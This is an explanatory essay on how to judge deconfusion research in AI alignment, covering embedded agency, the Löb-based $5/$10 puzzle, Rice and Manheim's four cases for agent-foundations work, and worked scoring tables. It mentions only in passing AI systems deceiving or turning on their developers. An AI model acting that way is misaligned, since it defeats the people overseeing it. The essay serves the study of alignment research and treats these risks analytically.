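# Judging deconfusion research when researchers disagree about its eventual use

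## What deconfusion research is and why its use is disputed

Deconfusion research aims to let people think coherently about a topic whose basic concepts are still muddled. The name comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In that field, the topic is most often agency, or what it means for something to have goals, form beliefs and act on them. Researchers usually cannot say in advance how anyone will use the clearer concepts, which makes the work hard to judge.

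Suppose a paper gives a more precise definition of an agent and proves theorems about it. Three competent readers check the proofs and find no mistakes. One thinks the result is essential to building safe AI, another thinks it is mildly useful, and the third thinks it is irrelevant. All three understand the paper, but they disagree about what researchers will need to make powerful AI safe. A judge who has to grade the paper or decide whether to fund its author cannot wait for them to agree.

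### The definition and its neighbours

Nate Soares (2018) set out the idea of deconfusion in a research update for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He uses the word to mean becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students now handle without trouble. *Deconfusion*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of this debate, gives the word a narrow sense (a branch of alignment research) and a broad one that covers any subject.

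MIRI's work on logical induction illustrates the definition. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner has not yet proved or refuted. A few years earlier, Soares and his colleagues could not write down any theory of how to do this sensibly, even in principle. He was excited by the fact that they now could, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm. He wrote that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction and were not supposed to, so counting its users would measure something he never promised. Judging the method without counting users requires other evidence, and Soares conceded that for the moment this evidence was mostly abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He guessed that most outsiders would find MIRI's research of academic but not practical interest.

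Several other activities resemble deconfusion, and most of them appear in a list of sample projects that Dovetail, a small research group that studies agents mathematically, published for prospective fellows in August 2025. One project is to write an explainer for Brudno's theorem, a 1983 result about the complexity of trajectories in dynamical systems. This is distillation, which means helping others understand a result that somebody already understands. Another is to extend a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd from a single time step to several. This may be hard, but it is ordinary problem-solving, because the question is already well posed and a mathematician would recognise an answer. A third, "formalizing the fragility of value", is the only one of the three that is deconfusion in the full sense. It concerns the idea that leaving out one small part of what people care about could lose most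 of what matters. Nobody has a statement to prove yet, so someone first has to decide what "value" and "fragile" should mean in mathematical terms, and could decide badly even if every later theorem is correct.

Deconfusion overlaps a little with distilling and explaining ideas. Soares expects it to end in distillation, as when Maxwell compressed hundreds of pages of Faraday's notes into a few equations. Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, called deconfusing himself the "sole guiding principle" of his research choices, and he treats explaining an idea to others as a way to find gaps in his own understanding.

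Basic research is a much wider category than deconfusion research. A chemist who measures the properties of a new compound with no application in mind is doing basic research, but the chemist generally knows what a compound is and lacks only data. Altair, who now co-leads Dovetail, thinks his own field has the information it needs but lacks an understanding of it (*Agent foundations*, 2025). Deconfusion work in alignment also has a practical purpose from the start, even if that purpose takes a long time to achieve. It can include building software, as the new projects that Soares announced in 2018 did to test the researchers' intuitions. He still classed them as deconfusion because they aimed to clarify concepts rather than improve the performance of existing systems.

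### Agents inside the world they act on

Most of the disputed work is in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they reason. Researchers pursue it in the hope of making powerful AI safe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is the field's best-known statement of what is confusing about agents. Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures. Playing well means finding the presses with the best results. If he is clever enough, he can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter or copy his brain.

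The best-developed formal model of such a player is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI itself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this type "dualistic".

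A person planning his own life faces complications that a video game player does not. His decision is part of the world he is reasoning about, and he will take only one of his possible actions, so it is unclear what he is comparing when he compares his options. His head is smaller than the world, so he cannot store an accurate model of all of it. This is a problem for Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a set of possible worlds and rules out those that observation contradicts, because he cannot hold even one complete and correct candidate. He can also change himself, by study or by surgery, and would like some assurance that he will still want what he wants today. And he consists of parts, which may work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant build four research problems on these complications: how to choose, how to model a world larger than oneself, how to create a trustworthy successor,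 and how to keep one's own parts working toward the same ends. They warn that the four problems are intertwined.

The trouble about choosing is more than a play on words, as a small puzzle about money shows. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much it gets. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then the probability of its taking the five is zero. The usual formula for what would follow from an action A,

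P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A),

then comes out as 0/0.

An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Suppose its program searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If a proof of P exists, a long enough search will find it and the agent will take the five. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about its own program. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "a proof of P would make P true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, the search finds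 it, and the agent takes $5 when it could have had $10, even if it is given more time to search.

Demski and Garrabrant don't expect a real AI system to lose money this way, and they say they are not linking such puzzles to particular failures. They see the puzzle as a sign that the concept of picking the best option breaks down when the chooser is part of the situation, and they think developers who build powerful systems with concepts like that are in a bad position. They compare their work to science rather than engineering because it starts from whatever is confusing and works forward, while an engineer starts from a requirement and works back. The comparison is fair, but it leaves a judge without the requirement they would normally check a result against. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges that the field's problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria" and that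 part of solving one is finding definitions that people generally come to accept.

### Who does this work and who doubts it

Few people do deconfusion research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that there are about 620 full-time posts in technical AI safety, and lists MIRI's agent foundations work, with ten posts, as closed in 2024. MIRI has since turned to public communication. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* counts more than 500 people, "in some sense", working on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting current models by optimising their output. The two counts use different methods, but either way agent foundations is a very small share of the field.

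Dovetail is one of the more visible groups. A grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds its team, which was planned to have two leaders and four to six other people and was still recruiting in April 2026 (Oxford Mathematical Institute, 2026). Iliad, which organises meetings on the mathematics of alignment, runs a conference series on the subject. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced the third conference for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, with about 35 places and sessions on topics including decision theory, causality and logical induction. Iliad's broader alignment conference, planned for August 2026 in Berkeley, had room for more than a hundred people. Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which studies agents using the mathematics of what a learner can achieve. The index at LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* includes two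 of the agenda's papers from 2025 and a call for mentees from January 2026. Dellago has announced AIXI Labs, a new organisation that plans to work on AIXI and related theory.

Interest has also spread beyond alignment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, use Demski and Garrabrant's idea of embedded agency to build a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and so cooperate. The paper is mainly about how learning agents can cooperate with one another. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also draws on embedded agency, but its joint model treats actions and observations as a single random process and groups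 together all pasts that lead to the same forecast.

Some of the sharpest doubts about deconfusion research come from within the field. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth (2026) criticizes the field's slogan, which he thinks people use partly to signal membership. The slogan suggests that the right concepts are missing, but Wyeth points to a large literature in statistics, economics, game theory and computer science that already shares powerful ones. He puts the probability that "confused" is simply the wrong description at about 65%. He compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and hard limits but otherwise a great variety of mechanisms. He wants researchers to pick narrower confusions that bear on safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably accept correction from another.

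A commenter replied that the slogan means something different, namely that the prevailing theory, on which agents maximise expected utility, has enough anomalies to suggest that a better one can be found. Wyeth answered that he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another reply was that the comparison with life counts against his view, because biologists in 1900 had the theory of evolution but still knew nothing of gene regulatory networks, the systems by which genes switch one another on and off. The disagreement matters because a paper about agency in general deserves more credit if a clean general theory exists. The exchange ended without agreement, and neither side had evidence that could have settled the question.

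Altair had written that he finds it hard even to imagine how experiments would bear on his work, since the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet and current models do not display what he is studying. A reader who does not work on AI safety objected that humans already exist, as do AI models with some agency that anyone can query cheaply. If a theory of agents has no consequences for either, why trust it about future machines? The objection seems right, but it counts only against confidence that a concept applies to real systems. It leaves open whether the concept is clearer than what came before. Dovetail holds that its theorems should apply to machine learning systems, so a sceptic could look for their consequences there.

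Many researchers who work on current models have a simpler reason for being indifferent to deconfusion research. Arb Research summarises the thinking behind iterative alignment as a set of assumptions, including that language models do not seem very dangerous, might scale to general intelligence, and change fairly smoothly as they scale. People who accept those assumptions have little need for a theory of agency, however good it is, while those who expect powerful goal-directed systems to arrive suddenly may think such a theory is indispensable.

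### Four questions to keep apart

"Is this paper any good?" can thus mean at least four things. *Is the concept good?* That depends on how exact it is, how well it fits the clear cases, and what it allows people to prove. *Are people less confused?* The evidence is how they reason before and after they encounter the concept. Even an excellent definition makes only its author less confused if nobody else absorbs it. *Will anyone use it to make AI safer?* That depends on what future AI systems are like and what other people do. *Should someone support more such work now?* That also depends on cost, timing, and what else the same money and talent could achieve.

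The answers can differ for a single piece of work. Soares believed that logical induction had made him and his colleagues less confused, but that practitioners had no use for it yet. Meulemans and colleagues have found a use for embedded agency, but mainly in the study of cooperation. Wyeth rejects the slogan but still wants Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel, who work directly on the general confusion, to continue their current approach. Altair wrote in 2023 that one more person would probably do more good by helping to slow AI development than by joining agent foundations, but he stayed in agent foundations because he is best at theory.

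## Identify which claim of usefulness is being made

People who say that research on agents will help make AI safe may be claiming that it will produce a few useful insights, or that it will produce a theory that predicts the behaviour of any machine. Evidence against one claim may not count against another, so a judge has to know which one a researcher is making. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts the claims into four "cases" for highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), MIRI's older name for its research on agents. The four cases grew out of Issa Rice's forum post *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), in which Rice complained that nobody could tell what the two sides disagreed about.

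### The four cases

*Incidental utility* is the most modest claim. Its defenders think the research improves understanding of some topics that bear on safety, and so has some value. They don't claim it is more valuable than other research, or that AI will go wrong without it. Rice and Manheim's example is Wei Dai, who argued that decision theory helps people understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures in AI. Explaining one such failure would count as success. Finding a better research agenda would not refute the claim, but showing that the work does net harm would. The same results might, for instance, help developers build powerful AI sooner. Dai has made that argument too, and gave it as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

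Altair is closer to thinking agent foundations work is necessary than to defending this case, although he would assign one more person to slowing AI down rather than to studying agents. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, he says that nobody has any part of AI safety handled, and that if he worked on policy, he would be hoping for someone else to get agent foundations done.

People who make the *deconfusion* case claim that becoming less confused about agency will help to align AI, and that there is no hope of aligning it otherwise. Rice and Manheim find versions of this claim in the writing of Soares, Demski, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI. The case doesn't depend on reaching an exact theory. Demski doubts that there is a "true rationality out there in the world", yet thinks safety work is fairly hopeless while people remain so confused. The expected help is diffuse.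 Soares wrote in 2017 that the research should help "in a gestalt way" with many kinds of failure. He compared the mistakes he feared to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which created security holes that programmers still struggle with. The deconfusion case succeeds if clearer thinking helps developers avoid or notice mistakes like that. It fails if clearer ideas make no difference to how anyone builds AI, or if people could get the same clarity more easily from other research.

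*Precise specification* means a theory of rational agency so exact that developers could build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Demski has said he expects this to become possible eventually, but not necessarily that he is working towards it. Writing about AI in general in 2006, Yudkowsky described understanding rationality well enough "to build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Building one advanced system that a suspicious security expert could trust would count as success. The case fails if no such theory exists or if nobody can use it.

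*Prediction* is the most ambitious case. Its defenders want a theory that can predict roughly what any agent will do, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who had argued for it, although critics sometimes seem to assume that MIRI does. The researcher John Wentworth says he is working towards it, and compares it to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing logically to quantum mechanics but lets physicists predict what they could never calculate from first principles. To succeed, the theory would have to make correct forecasts about systems that the theorists did not design, in every important class.

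Kosoy thinks this goal is too ambitious. She cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can settle interesting questions about the behaviour of every possible program, and would want constraints on the agent's design. The theorem counts less against Wentworth's goal than it seems to, because he wants rough forecasts and could restrict them to agents that people might build. But he then has to say which agents he means by "any agent".

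### One understood agent, or every agent

Rice and Manheim explain the difference between the two most demanding cases with a piece of logic, building on a distinction of Demski's. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict how the AI system x will act in a satisfying way". Precise specification requires a theory that makes P true of at least one advanced system, and prediction requires a theory that makes it true of all of them:

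∃x P(x) (there is some x for which P holds)

∀x P(x) (P holds for every x)

When Rice and Manheim discuss building an agent, they use "satisfying" to mean, among other things, that a security-minded person can be confident the agent is aligned. Some agents are not aligned, so nobody could be confident of that about every agent. For the universal claim, P can therefore cover only understanding and prediction. Developers might use such a theory to predict, correctly, that their system will turn on them, and they would still need to find a safe one.

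The two readings also differ in what other people must do for the theory to be useful. If the theory covers only one design, somebody has to build that design. Even a correct theory of this kind is useless if another company trains a dangerous system by ordinary methods first. A theory that covers every agent does not require any company to change its methods. The existential claim is also harder to refute, because however many designs fail, another might still work.

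Some current theory falls between the two. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) promotes work in learning theory that would supply "predictive indicators of failure" for trained models. These predictions would cover only how learning goes wrong in the type of system that companies already build.

### The argument as a formula

Rice and Manheim condense the argument for making HRAD a priority into a Boolean expression, which with letters for its parts reads

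S and M and (I or (F and U) or R).

The table defines each letter and names someone who doubts that claim. Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy when he wrote his critique in 2017. Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano are AI safety researchers, and Steven Pinker is a psychologist.

| Link | Who doubts it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| S: AI safety matters | Pinker | People able to design advanced AI would also test it |
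| M: safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed | Dewey | Training AI to reason in ways that people approve of looks promising |
| I: even an imprecise theory would help to align AI | Shah | Too many steps separate the theory from the AI |
| F: someone can find a precise theory | Shah, Christiano | Good reasoning may be "messy" in its details |
| U: people can use a precise theory to align AI | Dewey | It may cost too much to apply, and has no good precedent |
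| R: someone can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents | Kosoy | The problem is intractable without limits on the design |

A supporter has to establish S, M and one of the three alternatives in the bracket. A critic who grants S and M has to refute all three alternatives, though refuting either F or U is enough to refute "F and U". As riceissa points out, two people may in the worst case have to settle every part before they know who is right, but they can stop if they already agree on S, M and I.

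The formula leaves out incidental utility because that supports a weaker conclusion. No term like U accompanies R, so the formula treats finding a predictive theory as enough by itself, although Rice and Manheim elsewhere allow that such a theory might not help with alignment. The formula also has no link for the claim that *this research* will produce the theory, and one of the better objections is to that claim. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, commented on the 2020 post that he was very excited about deconfusion and about imprecise theories of intelligence, but doubted that precise technical work would lead to them. He wanted more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. Elsewhere he argued that research on the safety of machine learning also involves deconfusion. Someone who agrees with him can accept every link in the formula and still decline to support HRAD.

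### Whether an exact theory exists and could be used

Dewey understood HRAD as the search for complete sets of axioms for aspects of reasoning. He could find no case of anyone using such axioms to design an AI system or fix a fault in one. The closest candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on, and neither seemed to have been applicable to real systems. He also thought it plausible that the axioms would be too taxing to apply and that approximations would lose the properties that made them attractive, though he said he had gathered no evidence about this. He gave mature HRAD research about a 20% chance of helping significantly if few people did other alignment research, and about 10% once he took that other research into account.

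Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, and noted that Bayesian arguments are used to justify machine learning methods. This is a fair answer to the objection that basic theory has no record of usefulness in AI. It gives less support to precise specification, since an engineer who uses Bayes to justify a method has not built an agent from axioms. Dewey's criticism applies best to precise specification, while much of what Soares defended was deconfusion.

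Kosoy has a more direct answer to the concern that a theory may be impractical to apply. Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, provably converges but is impractical for large problems. Deep Q-learning is practical, and its designers worked by analogy with the older method, but it had no known guarantee of its own when she wrote in 2020. One of her plans for alignment copies this pattern by proving that an impractical algorithm is aligned, then arguing informally and from experiments that a practical one is about as aligned. If that worked, it would not matter much that the exact theory is impractical, but the proof would not cover the system that people actually run.

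The debate about "realism about rationality" is over whether an exact theory exists at all. Ngo introduced the phrase in 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation. Biologists need the concept of fitness but cannot write an organism's fitness as a simple function of its traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo linked his doubts about agent foundations to his doubts about realism about rationality. Wyeth's comparison of agency with life is a similar analogy.

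Demski answered that MIRI's view was closer to fitness, and that the difference mattered little. He argued that biologists without a theory of evolution should want one, even if fitness is messy. In the formula, Ngo was attacking F while Demski relied on I, so both could have been right. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, records that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo has since come to accept something very close to the view he criticised, which anyone citing his 2018 essay against a proposal should know. He still doesn't treat mathematics as the only route, though. More recently, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he called the principles of agency "scale-free" and inferred that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

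### Whether an inexact theory is enough

Shah's objection starts from the idea that people build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the machine code underneath, but in C has to remember that a large sum may not fit in the space set aside for it. Shah thinks that ideas that require this kind of attention to the layer below can support one layer above them, but rarely two. He counts at least two steps between MIRI's theories and the AI that matters, because the theory has to change machine learning and machine learning then has to produce the AI. He said he held this view with weak confidence.

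Rice and Manheim call such steps levels of indirection. They define a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels, and an imprecise theory as one that scales to at most one. This definition settles too much, because if advanced AI is two levels up, no imprecise theory can reach it, whatever the theory contains. Manheim had objected to the definition in a comment on the 2020 post, before he co-wrote the paper that kept it. He wrote that every added layer loses something, and that precise theories are better because people can work out how much. Economists, for example, know that their model of perfectly rational people is wrong, but they can begin to quantify by how much. Under his version, a judge can ask for an estimate of the error at each step.

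Demski replied to Shah with an example from computer security, where experts want an argument that rests on few, very likely assumptions and don't need an exact model of every attacker. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people actually build, and that an inexact theory two levels removed from it could hardly justify them. Another participant pointed out that people have founded governments on inexact theories of liberalism and run companies on inexact theories of management. Shah was willing to count these as things built one level up.

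Shah thinks some deconfusion is useful. He considers it important that researchers have cleared up the confusion in one of Soares's examples, the idea that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, which is directly about AI safety. He was also more optimistic about Kosoy's plans because they concern the system that people will eventually build. He granted that relying on evidence from existing systems looks worse if AI improves in a sudden jump, so that everything must be right beforehand, but this did not persuade him to adopt MIRI's strategy. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* makes the stronger claim that some aspects of a design will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. So the disagreement is partly about how much developers will be able to learn by trial and error. Shah's objection is strong unless the proposer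 can name the steps between a concept and a real system, in which case it is much weaker.

### The rocket analogy

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky defends research whose eventual use is unclear. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or celestial mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that nobody knows how to aim a rocket so that it reaches the Moon. Her colleagues study how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but tells him he is drawing "much too straight a line" between the mathematics and future rockets. Anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that nobody can solve it.

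This is the deconfusion case, and the puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills plays the same role as the cannonball. But celestial mechanics is a very exact theory, and engineers have built a great deal on it. A reader convinced by the story may conclude that agency has an exact theory too, though the deconfusion case does not require one. MIRI's historical precedents can mislead in the same way, since Turing, Shannon and Maxwell all produced precise mathematics.

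The story illustrates how safe AI might depend on theory, but it isn't evidence that it does. Readers know that a Moon landing needs celestial mechanics, but nobody knows yet whether safe AI needs a theory of agency. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that, historically, Newton's mechanics was useful but far from sufficient, and many of the other problems were at least as hard. Chemists had to find fuels that were powerful without being too unstable, and one oxidiser they tried, tetranitromethane, tended to explode and sever fingers. Engineers needed materials that could survive temperatures from about −155 °C to 1,650 °C. So even if theory is indispensable, it may not be the most urgent thing for the next researcher to work on.

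The analogy also breaks down because Beth's rocket goes nowhere useful until someone understands trajectories, whereas developers have made AI far more capable without a settled theory of agency. Demski thought in 2020 that people might well build capable AI "blindly" but would still need better understanding to align it with high confidence. A sceptic can reply that engineers who learned to build these systems without a theory might also learn to steer them without one, and the rocket analogy doesn't settle which view is right.

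### One result under all four cases

Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, shows how much the cases differ. If the claim is one of incidental utility, some researcher should eventually use the method to explain a particular failure, such as an AI that acts on a guess about a long calculation as if it had finished it. One good explanation would be enough to support the claim.

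If the claim is that the work reduces confusion, it can be useful even if nobody ever runs the algorithm. Soares worked on the problem because any machine that reasons realistically about the physical world will be unsure what follows from its beliefs, as well as unsure of the facts. We should expect people who understand this idea to stop relying on arguments in which an agent knows everything its beliefs imply, and to check real systems with that uncertainty in mind. The result has failed by this standard if they reason just as they did before.

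If logical induction is meant to serve as a precise specification, then it, or an approximation to it, would be a working part of an AI. Designers would also need a decision theory built on it and an efficient implementation, since the method currently takes a massive amount of computing power. A judge should look for a theorem about which of logical induction's good properties the approximation keeps.

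If logical induction is useful for prediction, someone should be able to use it to forecast, for example, how a language model's confidence in unproved statements will change as it gets more time to think, even if nobody built the model with logical induction in mind. Researchers could test such a forecast on existing models.

That machine learning engineers don't use logical induction is thus some evidence against precise specification, and says almost nothing about deconfusion.

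### Getting a proposer to choose

Ngo admitted in 2020 that some of his criticisms had missed what HRAD researchers actually relied on. Without a clear statement to attack, he wrote, a critic has to work out the position before rebutting it. It is better to make the proposer do that work, before anyone reviews the proposal:

1. Ask whether AI is likely to go wrong without this line of research. If the answer is no, the claim is incidental utility, and the proposer cannot also use it to argue that the work should come before everything else.
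2. If the answer is yes, ask whether the work would still help if it never produced an exact theory. A proposer who says that it would is making the deconfusion case and should list the steps from the clearer idea to a real system.
3. If only an exact theory will do, ask whether developers must build their AI to fit it. If they must, the claim is precise specification, and the proposer should say who would adopt the design. If the theory is supposed to work on whatever they build, the claim is prediction, and the proposer should say which systems it covers.
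4. Ask who would use this particular result, what they would do with it, and what finding would make the proposer give up the claim.
5. Let a proposer who relies on several cases write each one out separately. If one fails, they can fall back on another, provided that it was already on paper.

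## Check whether rival plans share the goal

If all the rival plans had an aim in common, judges could grade research by that aim without settling whose plan is right. For example, one person may want to build a safe agent from theory, another to understand the models that companies already train, and a third to halt AI development. All three might want people to be less confused about agency. Reducing that confusion would then be a shared instrumental subgoal, an intermediate aim that people with different plans all have reason to pursue.

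"Share" could mean any of three things here:

- *Benefit*: every plan gains something from the result.
- *Priority*: every plan gains more from the result than from the best other use of the same effort.
- *Ranking*: people with different plans put results in the same order of merit.

A judge who only wants to know whether a finished paper was worth having has to assess the benefit claim. A funder has to assess something closer to the priority claim, and a prize committee has to assess the ranking claim. The benefit claim is often plausible, but it doesn't establish the other two.

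### Every plan gains, but some would gain more elsewhere

Suppose a researcher can spend a year clarifying what an agent is. The numbers below are illustrative. Each row has its own units of progress, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Plan | Gain from clarifying agency | Best other use of the year | Gain from that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build agents from theory | 10 | Turn existing theory into algorithms | 4 |
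| Understand trained models | 3 | Run experiments on current models | 8 |
| Halt development | 1 | Explain the risks to legislators | 6 |

The research helps all three plans, so the benefit claim is true. The priority claim is false, because people who want to understand trained models would give up 8 to get 3, and people who want a halt would give up 6 to get 1. They can sincerely say the research would help them and still be right not to prioritize it.

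The top row represents the people John Wentworth describes in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), who think substantive progress on alignment is unlikely until someone answers questions such as how an agent models a world bigger than itself. Anyone who holds a strict version of this view should put something near 0 in the last column, because they expect other work to achieve little until those questions are answered. So a claim that the research is necessary mostly lowers the value of the alternatives, and only for people who believe it.

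The gain in the middle row is smaller. Cole Wyeth points out in *We are confused about agency* that it is easier to design a powerful, opaque learning algorithm than one whose knowledge people can read. He thinks researchers are still confused about what reading it would mean. A theory of concepts and communication might help, but once researchers know what to look for inside a model, most of the remaining work is experimental.

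As for the bottom row, Wyeth observes that people usually use the slogan "we are confused about agency" to argue for delaying AI until researchers have done certain mathematics. A more precise account of what nobody understands would strengthen that argument a little, but campaigners may already know enough. Wyeth suggests that MIRI understands agency well enough to recognise that nobody is prepared to build superintelligence safely. Legislators also seem unlikely to wait for more theorems before acting.

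The figures also depend on who has the year to spend. If the researcher in the table would be very bad at lobbying, the 6 might fall to 0.5, and clarifying agency would then be the better use of the year even for someone who wants a halt. Once a paper exists, the year has already been spent and the paper takes only the time to read it, so people who would have voted against funding it may all be glad to have it.

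The claim that every plan needs deconfusion can also overstate what the plans share. In *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021), the alignment researcher adamShimi argues that a lack of deconfusion holds up alignment "whatever the approach taken", but his examples concern different concepts. Alex Turner's mathematical definition of power-seeking clarifies an argument about why AI is risky. Some proposals need a clearer account of what it means for an overseer to know everything the model knows. Others need a clearer account of "myopia", a property that its supporters hope will prevent deception. He thinks even people who expect AI to turn out aligned by default would benefit from deconfusion, because it is unclear exactly what they expect to happen.

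Let H(c, p) mean that clarifying concept c would help plan p. The examples support

∀p ∃c H(c, p) (for every plan, there is some concept whose clarification would help it).

A shared subgoal requires

∃c ∀p H(c, p) (there is some concept whose clarification would help every plan),

with agency as the concept. This doesn't follow from the examples. Someone whose proposal depends on myopia may gain nothing from a theorem about agents in general. Wyeth says that nearly all the established agendas he knows of concentrate on some particular confusion that seems relevant to safety. That is sensible, but it means that they may have less in common than the word "agency" suggests.

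### When people with different plans rank results alike

Recall the three readers who thought the same paper essential, mildly useful and irrelevant. Their disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Suppose that all the value of a result r comes from how much it reduces confusion, call this q(r), and that the readers disagree only about how much it matters. Each plan p then multiplies the same score by its own weight, which is zero or more:

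V_p(r) = w_p × q(r)

Take one result that scores 8 and another that scores 5, and give the readers weights of 1, 0.2 and 0. The enthusiast values the results at 8 and 5, the lukewarm reader at 1.6 and 1, and the sceptic at 0 and 0. Nobody prefers the weaker result. This is true in general, because for any two results r and s,

V_p(r) − V_p(s) = w_p × (q(r) − q(s)),

which cannot be negative if r has the higher score. The readers could therefore serve on a prize committee together, even if two of them would rather spend the prize money on something else. In that case, the ranking claim is true and the priority claim is false.

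Unfortunately, clarity about agents is probably not a single quantity. A definition can be very exact but fit no system that anyone has built, or fit current models well but be too intricate to explain to outsiders. Suppose there are three criteria, and that the plans weight them as follows:

| Plan | Exactness | Fit to trained models | Ease of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build agents from theory | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
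| Understand trained models | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Halt development | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Result A is a theorem about ideal agents. Out of 10, it scores 9 for exactness, 2 for fit and 3 for ease of explanation. Result B is a rougher measure of how far a trained model pursues goals, and scores 5, 8 and 4. Result C is a similar measure that works slightly less well, and scores 4, 7 and 4. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives these totals:

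| Result | Build from theory | Understand models | Halt development |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| B | 5.5 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| C | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The theorist ranks A first, and the other two judges rank it last. None of them has made a mistake, and all three agree on every score.

They also agree that B is better than C. B is at least as good on every criterion, so no set of non-negative weights can put C ahead. When each of two results is better than the other on something, some set of weights will always reverse their order, though it may be a set that nobody holds. Subtracting B's total from A's shows exactly what the disagreement is about:

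4 × (weight on exactness) − 6 × (weight on fit) − 1 × (weight on explanation)

A wins when this is positive. If explanation gets a weight of 0.1, for instance, A wins only if exactness gets more than 0.55. A judge who weights exactness at 0.5 and fit at 0.4 gives exactness the most weight but should still prefer B, which scores 6.1 to A's 5.6.

An author who wants support from several camps should therefore work on the paper's worst scores. If someone extended theorem A to trained models and raised its score for fit from 2 to 8, A would score higher than B with both groups of researchers and only slightly lower, 5.1 to 5.3, with those who want a halt. Also making the exposition clearer, which is worth one more point, would put A ahead on every plan.

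One result is less likely to beat another on every criterion as judges add criteria. If scores were independent and never tied, the chance that one of two results would win on all of them would be 1 in 4 with three criteria and 1 in 32 with six. Real scores are probably not independent, since a researcher who defines things well may also explain them well. Still, adding criteria makes it harder for judges with different plans to agree, and combining the scores into a single total hides this problem because somebody has to choose the weights.

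Asking judges for scores and weights separately helps. If they disagree about whether B fits trained models, they can run an experiment, but if they disagree about how much fit matters, they will be arguing about their plans again.

### Whether clarity needs a purpose

The judges in these examples agree on what it means for a concept to be clear. If that also depends on the plan, rival plans are less likely to share a goal. adamShimi defines deconfusion as dissolving confusion by reducing a topic to better understood ideas, "with an application in mind". The researcher looks for the version of an idea that helps with the application, rather than for its essence. He compares this to writing a computer function, where the programmer's reason for writing it affects what counts as good enough. A programmer writing it for work will probably care how easy it is to maintain, while one writing it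 out of curiosity may not.

Some early readers complained that not all deconfusion has an application. He answered that anything can count as one, including curiosity. Almost all deconfusion then meets the requirement to have an application, so the requirement does little to separate good deconfusion from bad. It is more useful as an instruction to say what the clarification is for, since two people who clarify "goal" for different purposes may both succeed with different definitions.

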